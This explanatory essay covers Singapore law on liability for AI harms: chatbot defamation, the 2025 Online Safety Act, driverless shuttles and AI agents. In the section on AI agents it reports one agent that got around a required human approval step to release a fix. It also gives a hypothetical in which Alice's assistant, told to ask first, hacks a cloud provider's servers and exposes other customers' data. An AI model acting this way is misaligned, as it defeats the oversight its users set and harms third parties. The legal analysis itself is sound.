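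The agency would say that none of its employees wrote the answer or even saw it. In the title of a two-part article on Google and copyright, published in 2011, Chik asked whether the search company was a "perpetrator or facilitator". The agency would like to be a facilitator, but a search company can point to the person who wrote the offending page, and no person wrote the chatbot's answer. The agency also set up the chatbot specifically to talk about candidates. It should probably be treated as having published the answer, although a court might hesitate to hold it liable for words it knew nothing about. The agency would deserve less sympathy if the candidate had complained and the chatbot had then repeated the accusation to another employer.

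The claim against the developer is less certain. Its model generated the sentence, but the agency chose what the chatbot was for and who could use it. Both businesses might cite a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. That might persuade a court that a sensible reader wouldn't take the answer literally, but the argument is awkward for the agency because it offers the chatbot as a source of information about candidates.

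**Negligence.** The agency could foresee that a false criminal record would cost the candidate a job, and their relationship was close if she had registered with it. A court might still be reluctant to impose a duty of care if this let claimants avoid defamation's defences. If there was a duty, a court would consider whether the agency had tested the chatbot with real names or blocked questions about criminal records. The developer's relationship with her is more distant, but the claim against it would be stronger if it knew that the model tended to attribute crimes to innocent people and told nobody.

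Negligence can cover lost wages, but generally not distress alone. In *Reed*, the Court of Appeal noted that the categories of harm can grow. It had earlier allowed a negligence claim for loss of "genetic affinity" by a woman whose egg had been fertilised with a stranger's sperm instead of her husband's. Compensating ordinary distress over a chatbot's answer would go considerably further, so a candidate who found another job at once would do better suing under the PDPA or in defamation.

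### What the 2025 online safety Act adds

Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 gives victims of some online harms a regulator to turn to and new rights to sue. Parliament passed it in November 2025, and most of it came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development and Information issued Online Safety (Relief and Accountability)* (2026). The Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026) explains that a Commissioner of Online Safety can order the removal of harmful content or restrict the account of the person responsible. Victims can also sue people who post such content, administrators of online groups, and platforms that don't take reasonable measures after receiving notice of it.

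The Act initially covered five harms: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, harassment, stalking and doxxing (exposing someone's personal information online). Rahayu Mahzam said in *Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam* that the two image-based categories include AI-generated images. A student whose classmate posts a fake sexual image of her therefore has a new claim against the classmate, and possibly against a platform that ignores her notice.

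The job candidate gains much less. The two categories closest to her case are the publication of false material and the publication of statements harmful to reputation. Neither was in force when the Act started, and neither will carry a statutory right to sue, according to the Singapore Ministry of Law's list of harms. Once they take effect, she may be able to ask the Commissioner to act, but she will still need the older claims to get compensation. The Act's tort of "inauthentic material abuse", which covers harmful fake material, was also left for a later phase.

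The definitions in the Singapore Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025), as introduced in Parliament, seem to have been written mainly for social media. An online service doesn't "publish" material merely because another person publishes it there. A chatbot's operator can't easily use this exemption, since no other person wrote the answer. But publication also requires that the public, or a section of it, can see or hear the material. A chatbot's private answer to an employer about a job candidate probably doesn't meet that requirement, even if the candidate isn't hired because of it.

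## Whether Singapore should move beyond negligence

If nobody was careless over the faulty eye scan, the patient would be compensated only under a rule that doesn't depend on fault. Chik discussed the legal, regulatory and ethical challenges of AI and big data in a CNA938 radio series in August 2019, according to *Warren Chik on AI's regulatory challenges* (2019), a notice from the university's Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG). Neither the notice nor the title of his 2015 talk on drones reveals a view on liability rules for autonomous machines, so his published work appears to leave open whether Singapore should move beyond negligence. Other Singapore lawyers have debated the question, first for driverless cars and more recently for AI agents.

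### The 2020 report on autonomous cars

The Singapore Academy of Law, a membership organisation for the legal profession, published a report on accidents involving autonomous cars in September 2020. Chik was not on the subcommittee that wrote it. His centre was linked to the project through Chen Siyuan, who led the centre's work on autonomous vehicles and sat on the Academy's Law Reform Committee, according to Chen's notice, *SAL Law Reform Committee Report* (2020).

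A self-driving car leaves the human "driver" with less to do, so it is harder to blame an accident on anyone's driving. In *Attribution of civil liability for accidents involving automated cars* (2020), Chen, Lim and Lim considered how well existing rules would work for such accidents. The report examined negligence, product liability, strict liability and no-fault compensation, and made no firm recommendation. Its objections to strict liability were that insurance could become more expensive, companies might innovate less, and moving to a new regime has costs of its own.

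Somebody bears the cost of an accident under any rule, so the insurance objection is weaker than it looks. Under negligence, a pedestrian who can't prove fault bears that cost herself. Strict liability would shift it to companies and insurers, who can spread it across many passengers. Premiums might well rise, but part of the increase would cover costs that victims now pay.

One of the subcommittee's co-chairs, speaking in a personal capacity, later described the difficulty of proving what happened in an accident. According to CDOTrends' *Determining Liability When AI, Robots Cause Accidents*, he said the cause might be a hidden bug in a recent software update or a person's decisions shortly beforehand, and that retracing the events could be complex and costly.

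### An illustration: the shuttle and the software update

In a hypothetical case, a company runs driverless shuttles between a train station and an office park. One night the software developer releases an update meant to make braking smoother, and the operator installs it on every shuttle. The next evening, in heavy rain, a shuttle hits a woman on a crossing and breaks her leg. The previous version had handled the same crossing for months without trouble.

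| Rule | Who pays her | What she must prove | Result if everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whichever company was careless | A duty of care, a breach, and that the breach caused her injury | Nobody pays |
| Strict product liability | The shuttle's manufacturer or the developer | That the shuttle or its software was defective, and that the defect caused her injury | She is paid only if there was a defect |
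| Strict liability of the operator | The operator or its insurer | That the shuttle caused her injury | The operator still pays |
| No-fault compensation | A fund or an insurer | That the accident injured her | The scheme still pays |

The timing is an obvious reason to suspect the update, but it doesn't prove that anyone was negligent. The woman would want to know whether the developer had tested the new braking in rain, and whether the operator should have tried it on one shuttle first. She must also prove that the old version, or a properly tested new one, would probably have stopped in time. Her case against the operator would be much stronger if the developer had already sent out a fix and the operator hadn't installed it.

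The hard part of applying product liability is telling a defective software update from an imperfect one. Suppose the new version brakes slightly later in rain but causes fewer falls among standing passengers. A court could compare it with the old version, rival software or a human driver, and each comparison might give a different answer. A later patch wouldn't settle whether the update was defective. At a 2026 discussion on autonomous vehicles, one lawyer warned that if needing a patch made software defective, almost all software would be defective at some point. The lawyer was objecting to a proposed criminal offence, but the same problem would arise in a civil claim.

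Singapore would need new legislation before she could use this rule. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that the country's strict product liability laws don't cover losses from AI. They apply only in narrow contexts, such as consumer goods that fail specified safety standards. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will impose liability for defects in AI systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A pedestrian hit by a newly launched shuttle in Lyon could therefore have a claim that the woman in Singapore lacks, though the pedestrian would still face the argument about what counts as a defect.

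Under **strict liability of the operator**, the woman proves that the shuttle hit her and what her injuries cost. The operator pays, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. The dispute over the update is then between those two companies, which have the logs and the engineers. If she ran onto the crossing against a red light, the operator could still argue that her own carelessness should reduce the award.

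Under no-fault compensation, she would apply to a scheme instead of suing anyone. This is probably the quickest way to get her medical bills paid. But the operator and the developer would have less reason to test the next update properly, unless the scheme could recover money from careless companies or charge them higher premiums.

### Making the fleet operator pay first

The Ministry of Transport opened a consultation on autonomous vehicles on 4 May 2026. The current rules assume a human driver, as Rajah & Tann's *MOT Consults on Proposed Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Later that month the Singapore Academy of Law brought together 16 people with legal training, some from personal injury and insurance law and others from data protection and cybersecurity. It submitted their views to the ministry without adopting them as its own position (Singapore Academy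 of Law, 2026).

The injury and insurance lawyers largely wanted the victim to claim against one insured company, the fleet operator. They argued that a victim shouldn't have to work out which of many businesses was at fault, especially as some may have no presence in Singapore. The woman would need to prove only that the shuttle caused her injury, whether the reason was a bad update or a hacker. The companies would divide the bill among themselves afterwards. Some of the data and cybersecurity lawyers disagreed with making the operator pay first by default.

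The same injury lawyers wanted to keep the current fault-based regime. They rejected a no-fault scheme because they feared fraudulent claims, moral hazard (people taking less care when someone else pays) and unsustainable insurance costs. This is hard to reconcile with their other proposal. If the woman can recover from the operator without proving fault, the operator is strictly liable to her, even if the regime is still called fault-based. Fault would matter only when the companies divide the loss between themselves, or if she had been careless herself. If neither company was at fault, the operator would presumably have nobody to recover from and would bear the loss.

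Their objections also apply, at least in part, to their own proposal. A dishonest claimant can fake an injury just as easily when an operator's insurer pays as when a public fund does. The better argument for their approach is that it keeps driverless and ordinary vehicles under the same insurance system, so a pedestrian doesn't face different procedures depending on what hit her. That would also reduce the transition cost that worried the 2020 subcommittee.

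The proposal depends heavily on insurance. The injury lawyers said that insurers must not be able to refuse a claim merely because a software defect or a hack caused the accident, and there was strong support for requiring adequate cover before any autonomous vehicle goes on the road. The lawyers opposed letting companies insure themselves, since a foreign business could set up a local subsidiary with little money and close it when claims arrived. If cover failed, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all the country's motor insurers fund, would remain a safety net. The government plans to bring legislation to Parliament in 2027.

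### AI agents under existing law

A shuttle fleet is a fairly easy case for strict liability. It has a licensed operator, and its accidents are visible and happen in one place. AI agents, the subject of IMDA's paper, often lack these features. The paper draws on discussions between March and May 2026 among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. Chik is not listed among the members, who include officials, academics, lawyers in private practice, and employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Stricter rules could cost those three companies money, although the members' views don't represent their employers' positions.

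Most of the group thought contract and negligence could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. Contract works best between businesses that can bargain. For example, a company that lets agents buy supplies and reviews the purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel any order within the week. But contracts generally don't protect outsiders, and consumers rarely get to negotiate. IMDA describes a risk that every business in the chain disclaims responsibility, leaving the user with all of it. The Unfair Contract Terms Act limits such disclaimers in some cases, and the group wanted further study of whether more limits are needed.

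Negligence can also cover much unexpected behaviour, since only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. Suppose a company's trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could cause financial loss. This test becomes harder to apply as agents take on more varied tasks, since a general-purpose agent might cause a type of harm that nobody expected.

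Some members thought this difficulty is partly resolved because everyone now knows that agents behave unpredictably, so those who build and use them arguably foresee and accept the risk. Taken literally, this argument would make every harm foreseeable and remove one of the main limits on negligence. A narrower version is more convincing. After enough incidents in which agents get around restrictions, a developer can hardly say that it never expected one to do so. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

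The group tested these ideas on a hypothetical user called Alice, who tells her personal assistant agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. She has told it to ask her before taking any high-impact action. The agent needs her details from a document held by a cloud company, but the company's service is down for maintenance. Reasoning that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, the agent hacks into the company's servers. This causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

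The claims against the agent's makers could fail at almost every stage. The business that supplied the agent may have had no close relationship with the cloud company or its customers, and a duty to all of them would come close to a duty to the whole world. The losses may also be unrecoverable because hacking is so far removed from booking a class. The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". She had told the agent to ask first, and having to stay up and watch it would defeat the purpose of an assistant. The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

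Proof is also a problem, though the members disagreed about how serious it is. An expert can inspect ordinary code if the claimant can obtain it and pay for the work. With a trained model, the expert must also assess the training data, and no fixed number of examples makes a model properly trained. The agent's written reasoning might appear to admit fault, but it is generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Some members said that courts had always dealt with difficult evidence and could develop the law case by case. Others thought AI agents were fundamentally different. The second view seems closer to the truth for a claimant with a small loss, since the expert's fee alone could exceed the claim.

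The group also considered *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Its rule makes landowners strictly liable for the escape of certain dangerous things. Some members saw a useful analogy with an agent that gets out of control, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous. The analogy seems strained for a booking assistant, and the rule concerns things that people bring onto land.

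### Whose knowledge counts

Some legal rules depend on what a person actually knew or intended. If an agent follows its instructions, a court can treat its actions as carrying out the intention of whoever instructed it. These rules are harder to apply when the agent does something nobody asked for.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the relevant questions included whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that.

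These questions are much harder to ask about a system that learns, since its developers don't write down each response in advance and usually know nothing about the particular trade. IMDA points out that a company that controls an agent might then escape responsibility because the agent behaved unexpectedly.

The dissenting judge in *Quoine* instead asked whether every reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought the trades resulted from a serious error. This test would be easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't require finding a human who knew about the trade. But it makes contracts less certain, since neither side can be sure which bargains a judge will later consider reasonable.

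### Strict liability for agents

Strict liability would help the cloud company and its customers, who could recover their losses without tracing the fault through the model, the agent's design and Alice's instructions. Supporters in IMDA's group also thought it would make people more confident about using agents and encourage businesses to design narrower products with better safeguards.

Critics replied that users might become careless if somebody else always paid, and that businesses that had invested in safety would be treated like those that hadn't. The second objection is only partly right, because a business with good safeguards should have fewer accidents and so fewer claims to pay, and it could still recover a contribution from whoever was careless. Other members added that even a responsible developer had chosen to release a product it knew was unpredictable.

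A more serious objection is that nobody knows how large the losses could be. A shuttle can injure only the people in or near it, but one AI agent with access to a cloud service could expose thousands of documents within minutes. An insurer would struggle to price that risk, and small companies might stay out of the market.

It is also less obvious who should pay. One business supplies the model for Alice's agent, another the browser tools and a third the finished product. The group considered making several of them jointly liable, so that a victim could claim against any one and leave them to divide the cost. It also considered choosing one business to pay first, as with the shuttle operator. The supplier of the finished product seems the most natural choice, since it selects the model and sells the service, but it may be a small start-up with far less money than the model's developer.

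The group discussed several compromises. Parliament could limit strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, or cap the amount. It could also limit how far liability extends from the agent's action, which might allow a claim by the cloud company but not by its customers. That would make the risk easier to insure, but it would exclude the identity theft victims, who are probably the least able to absorb the loss.

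A more modest change would be to presume that a business was at fault unless it proved otherwise. The injury lawyers at the Academy's discussion mostly thought this unnecessary for shuttles, because the operator would have to pay the victim anyway. The presumption could be more useful for agents, where the developer has most of the evidence. But it would not help the cloud company's customers if each business could prove it had taken reasonable care.
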